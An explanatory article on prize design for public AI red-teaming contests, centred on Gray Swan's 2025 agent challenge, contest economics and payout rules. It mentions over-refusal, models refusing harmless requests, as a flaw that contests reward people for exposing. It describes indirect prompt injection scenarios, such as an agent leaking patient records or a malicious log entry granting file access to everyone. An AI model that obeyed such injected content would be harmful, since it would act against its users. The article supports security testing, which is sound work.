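# Staged and escalating prize pools for finding security flaws in AI systems

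## What is a staged prize contest for attacking AI systems?

A staged prize contest for attacking AI systems is a public competition in which a developer, a government body or a security company invites outsiders to make an AI model misbehave, and pays those who succeed. The organiser splits the contest into stages with separate rewards. It may add new targets each week with their own prize money, or pay more for harder targets. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has run several of the largest contests on its online platform, the Arena.

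Contestants do red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes the aim as finding as many ways as possible to break or hijack a system, so that its developer can patch the weak spots before release.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safeguards are meant to block, such as a recipe for a bomb. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden requests. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code editor. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile instructions into the chat, and the result can be hard to tell from a jailbreak. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions that make the agent act against its user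 in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, stresses that the user has done nothing wrong and may see an ordinary reply while the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A break is an attack that the contest's judges accept as successful. The attack success rate is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In Gray Swan's first contest on indirect prompt injection, contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. The paper divides breaks by tries, which gives a success rate of 3.2 percent. Dividing by submissions would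 give 12.8 percent.

Afterwards, researchers sort the breaks into attack classes, which are groups of attacks that exploit the same weakness by the same general method. They also test for transfer, which is when an attack found on one model also works on another.

Prize contests are related to the older bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw reported, with the amount usually based on severity. A bug bounty has no closing date and no winners. In a contest, the organiser picks the targets and sets an end date, and contestants usually compete for shares of a fixed pool, so each person's earnings depend on what the others find.

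### One contest from start to finish

The UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also funded it.

The organisers began by building targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan and the UK institute's paper on the contest, describes 44 scenarios and 22 models. Each scenario gave an agent a job and some rules, and told contestants which rule to make it break. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real patients or computers were at risk. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and an instruction to look up only the current user; the contestant had to extract another patient's records. Another sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and the contestant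 had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. Some scenarios called for indirect attacks. In an example from Gray Swan (2025), a user asks an agent to analyse some log files, and a malicious entry in one of them causes it to give every user access to every file on the system.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* allowed one account per person and required contestants to write every attack by hand, without automated tools. They had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest closed. The models appeared under code names, and trying to identify them could lead to disqualification. The model itself had to generate most of the harmful content, presumably so that contestants couldn't paste in the forbidden text and claim a successful attack when the model repeated it.

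Contestants attacked the AI systems through a chat interface in a web browser. A panel of AI judges ruled on each attempt immediately, so a contestant whose attack failed could revise it and try again within minutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts over the month, more than 62,000 of which succeeded.

Contestants could appeal to a human if they thought the AI judges had made a mistake. Experts at the UK institute helped calibrate the automated judging and reviewed the appeals. On April 2, four days before the contest closed, Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as a co-judge. Appeals could correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because contestants had no reason to dispute attacks that the judges wrongly accepted. When the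 organisers later selected high-quality attacks for reuse, they first checked the accepted attacks with a stricter AI judge.

Judging has since changed somewhat. For most scenarios in the later indirect prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues had a program check whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included hiding the attack from the user. An attack had to pass both checks to succeed. The program's result leaves little room for dispute, but the researchers based the passing score for the model's rating on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

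When the 2025 challenge closed, the organisers paid $171,800 to 161 people under rules that rewarded total breaks, speed and being first, among other things. Under Gray Swan's general terms, anyone who enters gives the company and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share the submission. The sponsoring laboratories received the full set of attacks, which they could use to build tests for their next models. The organisers also turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that they could run against any model. They planned to keep its leaderboard private so that developers could not just fit their models to known attacks.

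Access to the data varies by contest. After the indirect prompt injection contest, each participating laboratory got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), while the British and American institutes got all the data. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model, but not on any closed model.

### Three meanings of "escalating"

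Organisers and commentators use "escalating" for designs that have little in common.

"Staged" can mean that new targets and new prize money arrive in instalments, called waves, on set dates. The 2025 challenge released new scenarios every Saturday for four weeks, with prizes tied to each week's release. The targets in a new wave need not be harder than those in the previous one.

A contest can be staged by difficulty, so that harder breaks pay more. Each of these stages is called a level, and a contestant must pass it to advance or to earn more. In a prompt injection challenge organised by people from Microsoft, the Austrian research institute ISTA and ETH Zurich, teams scored more points for solving harder levels, and their total points decided the ranking.

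The term can also mean a prize for one target that grows until somebody claims it. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs AI challenges on the Solana blockchain, put 70 percent of all the money players spent on credits into the prize pool for a single AI agent named King Arthur. By the company's count, 14,959 people sent the agent 64,526 prompts, and five of them succeeded, taking more than $28,000 in cryptocurrency between them. Sponsors, rather than players, funded the 2025 challenge.

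An organiser can combine these designs, for instance by opening a harder level each week. A pool can also grow for reasons unrelated to its design. *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* advertised the 2025 challenge at "$130K+". According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the pool rose to $170,000 after Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined as sponsors. It ended at $171,800. This growth came from successful fundraising, so it is not evidence of how contestants respond to a prize designed to rise.

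### Why pay outsiders at all?

Testing models with a benchmark is cheaper than running a contest because there are no prizes to pay, and the results are easy to compare because software replays the same stored attacks against every model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues against relying on benchmarks. It says security tests have to keep changing because real adversaries continuously look for new attacks and tailor them to a particular target and its defences. Contests set people against real models and defences, and so give a better idea of how those defences will hold up. CAISI adds that this matters more as models become robust to well-known attacks.

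In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan objects that the behaviours in a benchmark are set in advance and that its attacks do not adapt. Fixed behaviours become a problem as the benchmark ages. Once the attacks are public, a developer can train against them, and a better score may then mean only that the model recognises those particular attacks. Attacks that do not adapt would be a problem even on the day of publication, because a stored attack stops when the model refuses, while a person rewords it and tries again. A model can do well on such a test and leave its developer with what Zou calls "a false sense of security".

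Decent evidence supports the point about adaptation. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes how Cisco, a networking and security company, tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and attacks over several turns of conversation. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent over several turns. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it rose from the low single digits to nearly 25 percent. The rate fell for Amazon's three Nova models, and one of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn rate of all the models, at about 8 percent. So a single-prompt test can even rank models in the wrong order.

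But Cisco found all this without holding a public contest. Its results support testing with attackers who adapt, which a company's own staff or attack software can do. The case for paying strangers also depends on a large and varied crowd finding things a small team would miss. Zou makes a version of this claim when he describes the Arena as a test against essentially the whole world's red teamers, and Gray Swan says that public red teaming gives a signal that internal testing often misses. This is plausible, but Gray Swan's write-up of the 2025 challenge does not compare the results with internal testing of the same models. Neither Gray Swan nor CAISI is a neutral judge of whether contests are worth the money, because Gray Swan sells adversarial testing, and CAISI helped to analyse the contest it was writing about and receives data from it.

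Organisers have motives besides measurement. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) gives education as one reason for holding that contest, which let people try indirect prompt injection in a safe but realistic setting. The 2025 challenge was also a way to recruit, since its ten best contestants could get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

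Contests are imperfect measurements because contestants choose what to attack. Their effort is spread unevenly across models and scenarios, and a few skilled people can account for much of the result. Contestants may also know more than a real attacker would. In the indirect prompt injection contest, they could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the success rates as measures of security in real deployments.

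Organisers use contests and benchmarks together. Contestants supply new attacks, and researchers turn a selection of them into a fixed test set, which then starts to become outdated. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat their contest each quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. In December 2026, Gray Swan announced a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, and it says it uses the Arena's challenges to identify emerging attack techniques and develop benchmarks (Gray Swan, 2026).

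### How large the pools have been

Gray Swan's main public contests offered the following sums.

| Date | Contest | Prize pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship | $40,000 |
| March–April 2025 | UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | $171,800 |
| Late 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 |
| October 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection Black | $300,000 |

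Dziemian announced the 2024 championship as a race to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. The third contest's date is inferred from the models it tested. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI as sponsors of the fourth contest and reports that new scenarios would appear every week through November 2. Gray Swan bills the fourth contest's prize pool as the largest ever.

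The prize pools grew unevenly. The second was more than four times the first, the third fell back to $40,000, and the fourth rose to $300,000. The UK institute and several leading laboratories sponsored the $40,000 contest too, so a shortage of backers does not obviously explain the drop. The smaller contests add to the unevenness. A challenge on dangerous reasoning offered $20,000 in May 2025, and Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), on hacking computer networks through coding agents, offered $100,000 in cash and prizes that November and December. Other companies have begun to offer similar sums. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a contest with a $100,000 pool in August 2026.

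## Why pay more for the harder stages?

Contestants choose which targets to attack and when to give up, so an organiser who wants them to look for a particular flaw has to offer enough money to make the effort worthwhile. Paying more for the harder stages does this without overpaying for the easier ones.

### The contestant's decision

Call the prize for a break V, and the contestant's chance of winning it p. The effort costs c, which might include paid access to a model, and the contestant could have gained a by putting the same time to its best other use. Entering and working makes sense if

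p × V > c + a

A contestant with a one in five chance of winning a $1,000 prize earns $200 on average. If the attempt takes ten hours and she could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, she would do better not to enter.

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) uses nearly the same condition in a mathematical model of contests in which companies post technical problems for outsiders to solve. Contestants weigh the expected award against the cost of effort, a cost for each trial and a fixed cost of taking part. The model sets the value of a contestant's alternatives at zero, so any forgone earnings have to be counted as costs.

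Harder targets raise c because they take more hours and more attempts. They usually also lower p, since a contestant may never find an attack that works. Rivals lower p whenever only the first or best attack wins. Terwiesch and Xu calculate the effect of rivals for what they call trial-and-error projects, in which equally able people each run independent trials and the best result takes the whole prize. A contestant's chance of winning is then her share of all the trials. With n contestants, each spends V(n − 1)/n² on trials and expects a profit of V/n² before the fixed cost.

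Suppose the prize is $10,000 and each trial costs $10. With two contestants, each runs 250 trials and expects to make $2,500, but with ten, each runs 90 trials and expects to make $100. If taking part has a fixed cost of $100, an eleventh person has no reason to enter. The maximum number of entrants is √(V/f), where V is the prize and f is the fixed cost, so an organiser who wants twice as many entrants needs four times the prize money.

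V includes more than cash. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder, a company that runs timed programming contests. About a third of its algorithm contests offered cash, and its executives saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Contestants also earned public ratings, which some employers wanted to see from applicants. Cash doesn't seem to explain the effort entrants put into the 2025 agent challenge either. Its $171,800 in prizes comes to about $86 for each of the almost 2,000 entrants, who averaged some 900 attempts. Some may have wanted the job interviews, and others presumably expected to do much better than average.

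### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI model has 20 easy flaws, each of which takes $250 of a contestant's time to find, and two hard flaws, which take $3,000 each. These figures are what the contestant could have earned elsewhere in that time, so they cover both c and a. Contestants are confident that they will earn the reward for any flaw they find.

| Reward per flaw | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total paid |
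| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 for any flaw | 20 | 0 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 for any flaw | 20 | 2 | $132,000 |
| $500 for easy, $6,000 for hard | 20 | 2 | $22,000 |

A flat $500 prize won't get the hard flaws found, because finding one takes $3,000 of someone's time. Raising the prize to $6,000 for every flaw would get them found, but the organiser would also pay $6,000 for each easy flaw that someone would have found for $500. Setting prizes by difficulty gets the same 22 flaws for $110,000 less than the flat $6,000 prize.

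The flat $6,000 prize also steers contestants away from hard flaws. An easy flaw returns 24 times what it cost to find and a hard one only twice, so contestants will compete for the easy ones first. When the organiser sets prizes by difficulty, both kinds return twice their cost, and someone who is good at hard problems has no reason to switch to easy ones.

If four equally good contestants race for the same hard flaw and only the first earns the reward, each has at best a one in four chance of winning. The $6,000 reward is then worth at most $1,500 on average to each contestant, and the organiser would have to offer more than $12,000 to cover the $3,000 of time each one spends.

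Contests that divide a fixed pool can run into the same problem. If a contest splits $22,000 equally among 22 breaks, each earns $1,000, which is too little to pay for the work a hard one takes. The people who could have found the hard flaws will look for easy ones or leave. An organiser can prevent this by setting aside a pool for the hard targets.

This argument assumes that a hard flaw is worth more than $6,000 to the developer. An easy flaw may be more dangerous than a hard one because more attackers will find it. Hard flaws matter most once the developer has fixed the easy ones, because they then determine how difficult the system is to attack.

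Terwiesch and Xu consider an award that gives the winner a share of what the solution is worth to the sponsor. Extra effort then raises both the chance of winning and the size of the prize. If the sponsor wants only the best solution and entry has no fixed costs, this award earns the sponsor more than a fixed prize. This holds for trial-and-error projects and for what they call ideation projects, such as logo designs, where equally able contestants have to guess the sponsor's taste. The advantage shrinks as the number of contestants grows. It may vanish in expertise-based projects, where contestants differ in skill and luck plays no part, because the weaker ones expect a small award and put in less effort. Red teamers differ a good deal in skill, so an organiser who pays by severity could lose some of the weaker ones too.

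Contest sponsors have long offered larger rewards for harder tasks. The British Longitude Act of 1714 offered £10,000, £15,000 or £20,000 for a method of finding longitude, depending on its accuracy (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000, *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*). TopCoder typically gives 250, 500 and 1,000 points for the three problems in a contest, with harder problems earning more.

### What else stages do

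The entry condition assumes that contestants know their chance of winning, but most newcomers to AI red teaming don't. An easy first stage lets them get a sense of it while risking only an evening. Someone who clears three levels in that time has reason to think better of her chances, and she may also have learned a method that she can build on. This argument for easy stages is plausible and fits Microsoft's stated aim of educating contestants, but how much people learn this way is an empirical question.

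Later stages can help identify the experts. Terwiesch and Xu suggest a contest with two rounds. A large crowd enters the first round without investing much, and those who do well go on to a private second round. With fewer rivals, each of them has a better chance of winning and so more reason to work hard. Terwiesch and Xu offer this as an idea for later research, without a proof, and note that some people will get through by luck rather than skill. Difficulty levels filter participants in a similar way, but without an invitation.

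The organiser can use levels to find out who is good. This is a safer reason for having them than another defence of sorting, which is that unequal contestants discourage each other, with the weak giving up and the strong coasting. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) finds no robust theoretical basis for that effect, at least in single-round contests. In one class of widely used models, differences between contestants can either lower or raise total effort.

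TopCoder's experience suggests that contestants may resist being sorted finely by skill. The company puts people with high ratings in one division, and newcomers and people with lower ratings in another. It then splits each division into rooms of at most 20, partly so that the size of the field doesn't discourage anyone and partly to spread the prize money. In its early years it tried filling the rooms in order of rating. Members disliked this, and from 2004 the company assigned them to rooms at random.

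New prize money also gives latecomers a reason to compete. If the whole pool depends on total breaks over four weeks, someone who joins in the third week or has a bad first week has almost no chance of catching up. A new wave with its own prizes lets both start level with their rivals, though contestants who know that more money is coming may hold back attacks for it.

Sela and Tsahi, in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, give this idea some theoretical support. They model a contest between two players, won by the first to win two matches. If the players are equally strong, dividing the prize money differently doesn't change their total effort. If they are unequal, the organiser gets more effort by adding prizes for the early matches than by giving all the money to the overall winner. The result is only suggestive here, because a contest with two players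 differs greatly from one with hundreds of people attacking dozens of models.

### What stages cost

In an easy stage, the developer may pay for flaws it already knows about. In the invented example, $10,000 of the $22,000 pays for 20 easy flaws. If the developer already knew about all 20, it effectively paid $11,000 for each of the two hard ones. That could still be reasonable if the easy stage brought in the people who found the hard flaws, but then the organiser should count the $10,000 as a recruitment cost.

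Organisers can also misjudge which stage is hard. If the organiser in the example labels five of the easy flaws as hard, the bill rises from $22,000 to $49,500 for the same finds. The opposite mistake costs less money but is probably worse. If the organiser labels the two hard flaws as easy and offers $500 for each, nobody works on them, and the organiser may conclude that those parts of the model are secure.

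Before TopCoder sets the points for a problem, its designer and an experienced quality engineer try to solve it within the contest's 75 minutes. The difficulty can still be a surprise. Boudreau and colleagues describe a problem about basketball strategy that 338 people opened. Only 66 submitted an answer, and 47 of those answers passed. One contestant recalled expecting to take the medium problem slowly, getting nowhere for 15 minutes, and then seeing that nobody else had submitted anything. By contrast, 82 percent of the 264 submissions to a problem about stacking playing cards were correct.

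AI contest organisers have a harder job because they can't work out the answer in advance. They often don't know whether a new model has a particular flaw. A target can also suddenly become easy when someone finds a method that works on it. Organisers who release targets in waves can at least use the results of the first wave to set prizes for the second.

### One large prize or several?

An organiser with a fixed sum can put all of it on first place or divide it among several prizes. Moldovanu and Sela analysed this choice for contests with three or more contestants who differ in ability. Each contestant knows her own ability but only the general spread of her rivals' abilities. They choose at the same time how much effort to make, and they spend that effort whether or not they win. Whoever makes the most effort takes first prize. The contestants are risk-neutral, so a sure $100 and an even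 chance of $200 are worth the same to them. The organiser wants as much total effort as possible.

The best way to divide the prize money depends on how contestants' costs rise with effort. Costs are linear if the tenth hour of work costs as much as the first, concave if each extra hour costs less than the one before, and convex if each costs more. With linear or concave costs, the organiser gets the most effort by giving everything to the winner, whatever the spread of abilities. With convex costs, several prizes may do better. Moldovanu and Sela illustrate this with an economics lecturer who gives $20 to the student who claps longest at the end of his course. Clapping hurts more the longer it goes on, so they recommend several prizes.

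Moving money from first prize to second leads the strongest contestants to ease off, because the gap between the two prizes is smaller, and weaker ones to work harder, because they have a realistic hope of coming second. When each extra hour of work is harder than the last, the strongest contestants, who are already working the most, cut back less in response to a smaller first prize, and the extra effort from everyone else can more than make up for it.

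In one of the paper's examples, three contestants have abilities drawn evenly from a range in which effort costs the weakest twice as much as the strongest. With linear costs, the formulas imply that replacing a single prize with two equal ones would cut total effort by about 15 percent. When cost rises with the square of effort, the best split is about 63 percent for first place and 37 percent for second. Organisers can also charge an entry fee or set a minimum standard to keep out weak contestants, but with squared costs, two prizes still beat a single prize combined with the best possible fee.

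Terwiesch and Xu also find that winner-takes-all is best for trial-and-error and ideation projects when contestants are risk-neutral and equally able. For expertise-based projects, whether winner-takes-all is best depends on how skill is distributed among the contestants.

Neither result applies easily to AI contests. In the 2025 challenge, people wrote attacks by hand for up to a month, presumably in their spare time, and the tenth hour in a week is harder to find than the first. This rising difficulty favours several prizes. Many contestants probably also dislike risk, since few people can spend a month working for a small chance at a large sum. Moldovanu and Sela suspect that several prizes are best when contestants dislike risk enough, though they don't prove it.

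More fundamentally, organisers differ in what they want to buy. Terwiesch and Xu say that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ones. A developer who has to fix a model would rather have 101 good reports, provided that they describe different flaws. If only the best attack wins a prize, a contestant who has found a lesser flaw gains nothing by reporting it.

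### How many contestants to let in

In earlier economic models, small fields were best, sometimes with just two contestants, because each extra rival lowers the others' chances of winning, so they put in less effort. Terwiesch and Xu disagreed in the case of sponsors who care only about the best result. In the $10,000 example above, two contestants run 500 trials in total and ten run 900, even though each of the ten does less. More trials make a better best result more likely, so open entry is always best for these sponsors in trial-and-error projects. In the same model, a restricted field is better for a sponsor who cares only about the average result.

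For expertise-based projects, Terwiesch and Xu argued that every contestant would put in less effort as more people entered, so open entry was sure to help only if skill varied enough to make up for the lost effort. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found mistakes in this part of the analysis. An extra entrant lowers each contestant's chance of winning but also raises the likely standard of the runner-up, so a very able contestant may have to work harder to stay ahead. With the mistakes corrected, open entry is best in more cases than Terwiesch and Xu had claimed.

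Boudreau and colleagues tested some of this with data from TopCoder. The company gave each problem to several rooms of contestants at once, and room sizes varied, partly because some who had signed up did not attend. The researchers compared rooms working on the same problem across 9,661 such contests, adjusting for contestants' skill. Each additional contestant lowered the average score, typically about 283, by 4.6 points but hardly changed the top score.

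With each added rival, the top score fell by 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single field, such as simple mathematics, but rose by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several fields. The researchers argue that single-field problems have standard solutions, so an extra person adds little except competition. When nobody knows which approach will work, an extra person adds another chance of finding it.

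Attacking a new model probably resembles the uncertain kind of problem, at least once the familiar methods have stopped working. The evidence therefore leans towards open entry. But nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people for 75 minutes, so it doesn't show what happens when the field grows from 200 to 2,000 people over a month.

An organiser who pays for many breaks should look at the total score as well as the average per person. By a rough calculation from the TopCoder figures, a room of 20 people would score about a fifth more points in total than a room of 15, though each person would do a little worse. But some of the extra output would be duplicates.

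*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examines how 2,775 individual contestants responded to added competition in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. When the field grew, the least skilled contestants performed about the same, those in the middle did worse, and the most skilled did better. Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts this pattern. The weakest have almost no chance with or without the extra rival. For a contestant in the middle, the newcomer is probably a direct competitor of similar skill. The best stand to gain enough that a little more effort to stay in front is worth it. So a large open field with a single set of prizes may discourage contestants of middling skill, and prizes for intermediate levels could give them something to aim for.

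Terwiesch and Xu also show that, in trial-and-error projects, a contest never beats doing the work in-house unless outsiders can run trials more cheaply, because the sponsor can run the same trials itself. If red teaming consisted only of trying thousands of variations, a laboratory with its own attack software would have little reason to pay outsiders.

### When one attack works on many targets

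In these models, a contestant solves one problem and can win with that solution only once. An attack on an AI system, especially a universal jailbreak, can win money on many targets, which changes the payoff a contestant can expect.

The hard flaw in the earlier example takes $3,000 of time to find, but adapting the attack to each further target might take only $50 more. At $500 per target, a contestant who breaks seven targets would then earn $3,500 for $3,300 of work. So a flat $500 prize can be enough to motivate the search for a hard flaw if the contestant expects to reuse the attack. At $6,000 per target, breaking ten targets would earn $60,000 for $3,450 of work, because the organiser has priced every target as though the contestant had to start from nothing. In the 2025 challenge, a contestant with a widely effective method had many chances to earn prize money.

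Because attackers can reuse a method, the best number of prizes also depends on what the organiser counts. If the organiser counts breaks, the first takes much more effort than the rest, so the cost function is concave. Moldovanu and Sela's result, taken literally, then implies a single large prize. But the organiser learns little from the tenth break with the same method. If the organiser counts attack classes instead, each new one is probably harder to find than the last, which makes the cost function convex and favours several prizes.

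A related weakness of the trial-and-error model is that it assumes contestants learn nothing from one trial to the next. A red teamer who sees how a model refuses can use that in her next attempt. This gives an advantage to people who start early and makes later levels easier for them than the organiser expected. A method that clears the first level may also clear the fifth. The organiser then pays a large prize for little extra work, and the fifth level no longer picks out the experts.

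An organiser can pay the full prize for the first use of a method and much less for repeats. Someone then has to decide when two attacks count as the same method, and contestants with money at stake will argue about it.

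## How is the prize money divided in practice?

In Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, a contestant could score one break for each pairing of a scenario with a model, which avoided arguments over whether two attacks used the same method. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, there were 968 pairings. Gray Swan released new scenarios in four weekly waves and split the $171,800 in prizes into five parts.

| Part | Amount | Who earned it |
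| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | The people with the most breaks, by wave and overall |
| Shared pot | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, at the same rate per break |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a given model in every scenario of a wave |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
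| First-time breakers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to score a break |

### The leaderboards

Half the money went to the people with the most breaks. The top 100 over the whole contest shared $45,000. The top 40 in each of the first two waves shared $10,500, and the top 60 in the third shared $20,000. The fourth wave counted only towards the overall leaderboard, so people who joined in the last week had no separate ranking to compete in.

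These prizes reward persistence, and Gray Swan spread them across 100 places. First place overall paid $2,000, little more than 1 percent of the pool, and tenth place paid $500. The other 90 places paid an average of about $390 each. In Moldovanu and Sela's model, several prizes can work better than one when each extra hour of work is harder than the last, and Gray Swan used many.

The leaderboards did not weight breaks by potential harm. Getting an agent to disclose a stranger's medical records counted the same as getting a homework helper to finish a student's whole assignment.

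Difficulty did not affect how the prize money was divided either. By Gray Swan's count of chats and breaks, contestants broke Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about once in every 15 chats, and the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering about once in every 68. Indirect attacks were also much easier than direct ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives success rates of 27.1 percent for indirect attacks and 5.7 percent for direct ones, though its counting method produces higher rates than Gray Swan's breaks per chat.

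Contestants kept attacking the hard targets, even though a flat price like this should draw them to easier ones. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the most chats of any model, 118,905 and 110,089, compared with 76,228 for Llama 3.3 70B. Hard targets take more tries, so these figures don't prove that contestants preferred them. But the limit of one break per pairing probably encouraged contestants to attack strong models, because someone who has broken the weak models in every scenario can climb the leaderboard only by breaking the strong ones.

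The best contestants seem to have eventually run out of targets. The top five all finished with exactly 924 breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. A five-way tie is hard to explain unless 924 was the maximum score. That number equals 44 times 21, and 21 is one fewer than the full set of 22 models, two of which Gray Swan added late. If 924 was the maximum, the leaderboard gave these five contestants no reason to look for more breaks after reaching it.

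### The shared pot

The $45,000 shared pot consisted of three $15,000 pots, one for the first two waves together and one each for the third and fourth. Gray Swan divided each pot equally among the breaks found in the waves it covered. In the organisers' example, 3,000 breaks would earn $5 each. With 15,000 breaks, each would earn $1.

Only the first 15,000 breaks in each pot counted, so the payment per break stopped falling at that point, but later breaks earned nothing. The three pots could cover at most 45,000 breaks, and contestants made more than 62,000. If Gray Swan's published total follows the same counting rules as the pots, at least one pot filled up and at least 17,000 breaks earned nothing from this part of the prize money.

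This arrangement benefits the sponsors by fixing their bill. In a bug bounty, sponsors pay for every extra valid report, but here the fifteen-thousandth break cost them nothing, because it only reduced what the other breaks were worth. The contestants carried the risk instead. They couldn't know what a break would pay until the pot closed or filled up, and those who worked late in a wave were more likely to find it full.

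A payout threshold limited the pot's value to people who had no hope of a leaderboard place. Gray Swan paid only those who had earned at least $100 across all the prizes, and carried smaller sums over to future competitions. A contestant relying on the pot would have needed 20 breaks at $5 each, or 100 at $1, so somebody who found a dozen would probably have received no money at the end of the contest.

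The pot therefore rewards contestants, mainly the regular ones, for finding many breaks. It gives them no reason to choose a serious flaw over a trivial one, or to spend a day on a target that might yield a single break. At $1 per break, they would earn less from that day than from an hour of easy breaks.

### The bounties and the smaller prizes

The $300 bounties offered far more per break but were harder to win. A contestant had to be the first to break a particular model in every scenario of that week's wave. The total of $25,800 covers 86 bounties, about one for each model in each wave. A wave had 11 scenarios on average, so a bounty was worth about $27 per scenario on top of any other winnings.

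These bounties encourage contestants to finish a model quickly, including the scenario where it resists most. They give a developer a complete set of breaks from a single attacker early in the week. But once someone has won, nobody else can earn that model's bounty in that wave, even if all of their methods are new. The bounty was also the same for every model, although at the average rates of chats per break, 11 breaks would take around 170 chats on Llama 3.3 70B and 750 on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

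If a human judge accepted an attack on appeal after the AI judges had rejected it, Gray Swan used the original submission time, so contestants could not be sure of a bounty until final confirmation.

The over-refusal prizes paid people to find harmless requests that models refuse. This helps to expose models that resist attacks by refusing almost everything, which would look good if judged only by the number of breaks. Each of the top 20 people received $500, so there was no reason to do more than stay in the top 20. People were ranked by the number of refusals they found, with no extra credit for finding one that would affect many ordinary users.

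The $100 prizes for newcomers were a recruitment cost. A newcomer could win one by breaking the weakest model once, and since the payout threshold was also $100, they could get paid without another break. People who had scored in an earlier competition were not eligible. The prizes probably provide little information about security, but a contest that depends on a large crowd has to keep newcomers from giving up early.

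### A second method earned nothing

Suppose a contestant gets the medical clerk from the 2025 challenge to disclose another patient's records on one model. Finding a second, quite different method on the same model would give the developer new information, because a fix for the first might not stop it, but it would earn her no points. She would do better to try her first method on the other 21 models or adapt it to other scenarios, where each success counts as a new break. She has a financial reason to look for another method only when the first stops working.

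The rule applied to each person separately, so someone else could break the same pairing and get full credit, even with the same idea. The 62,000 breaks average about 64 for each of the 968 pairings. Contestants had to keep their attacks private, so some will have found different methods independently, but Gray Swan didn't pay for originality. Sixty-four breaks of one pairing could be 64 different methods or one method that 64 people thought of.

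The organisers had far more breaks than they needed for their benchmark, which took at most five high-quality attacks from each pairing. A sixth distinct method on a robust model would probably have been more useful for the benchmark than another 50 breaks on a weak one.

Still, without the rule, a contestant could reword one successful attack, submit it hundreds of times and take much of the shared pot. Software can also enforce the rule without anyone having to judge how an attack works.

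Gray Swan did make such judgements for over-refusals, the part of the contest that had $10,000 in prizes. Each person's entries had to be "meaningfully distinct from each other", whichever models or scenarios they came from. The organisers didn't require this in the parts that paid for attacks, where applying the same standard to 62,000 breaks would have been much more work. One compromise would be to pay for second methods only on the most robust models, which have the fewest breaks to compare.

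### Who got the money

Gray Swan paid 161 of the almost 2,000 participants, or about one in twelve. The prize money averaged $2.77 per break. The top ten people on the overall leaderboard together earned $53,712, or 31 percent of the money, for about 14 percent of the breaks.

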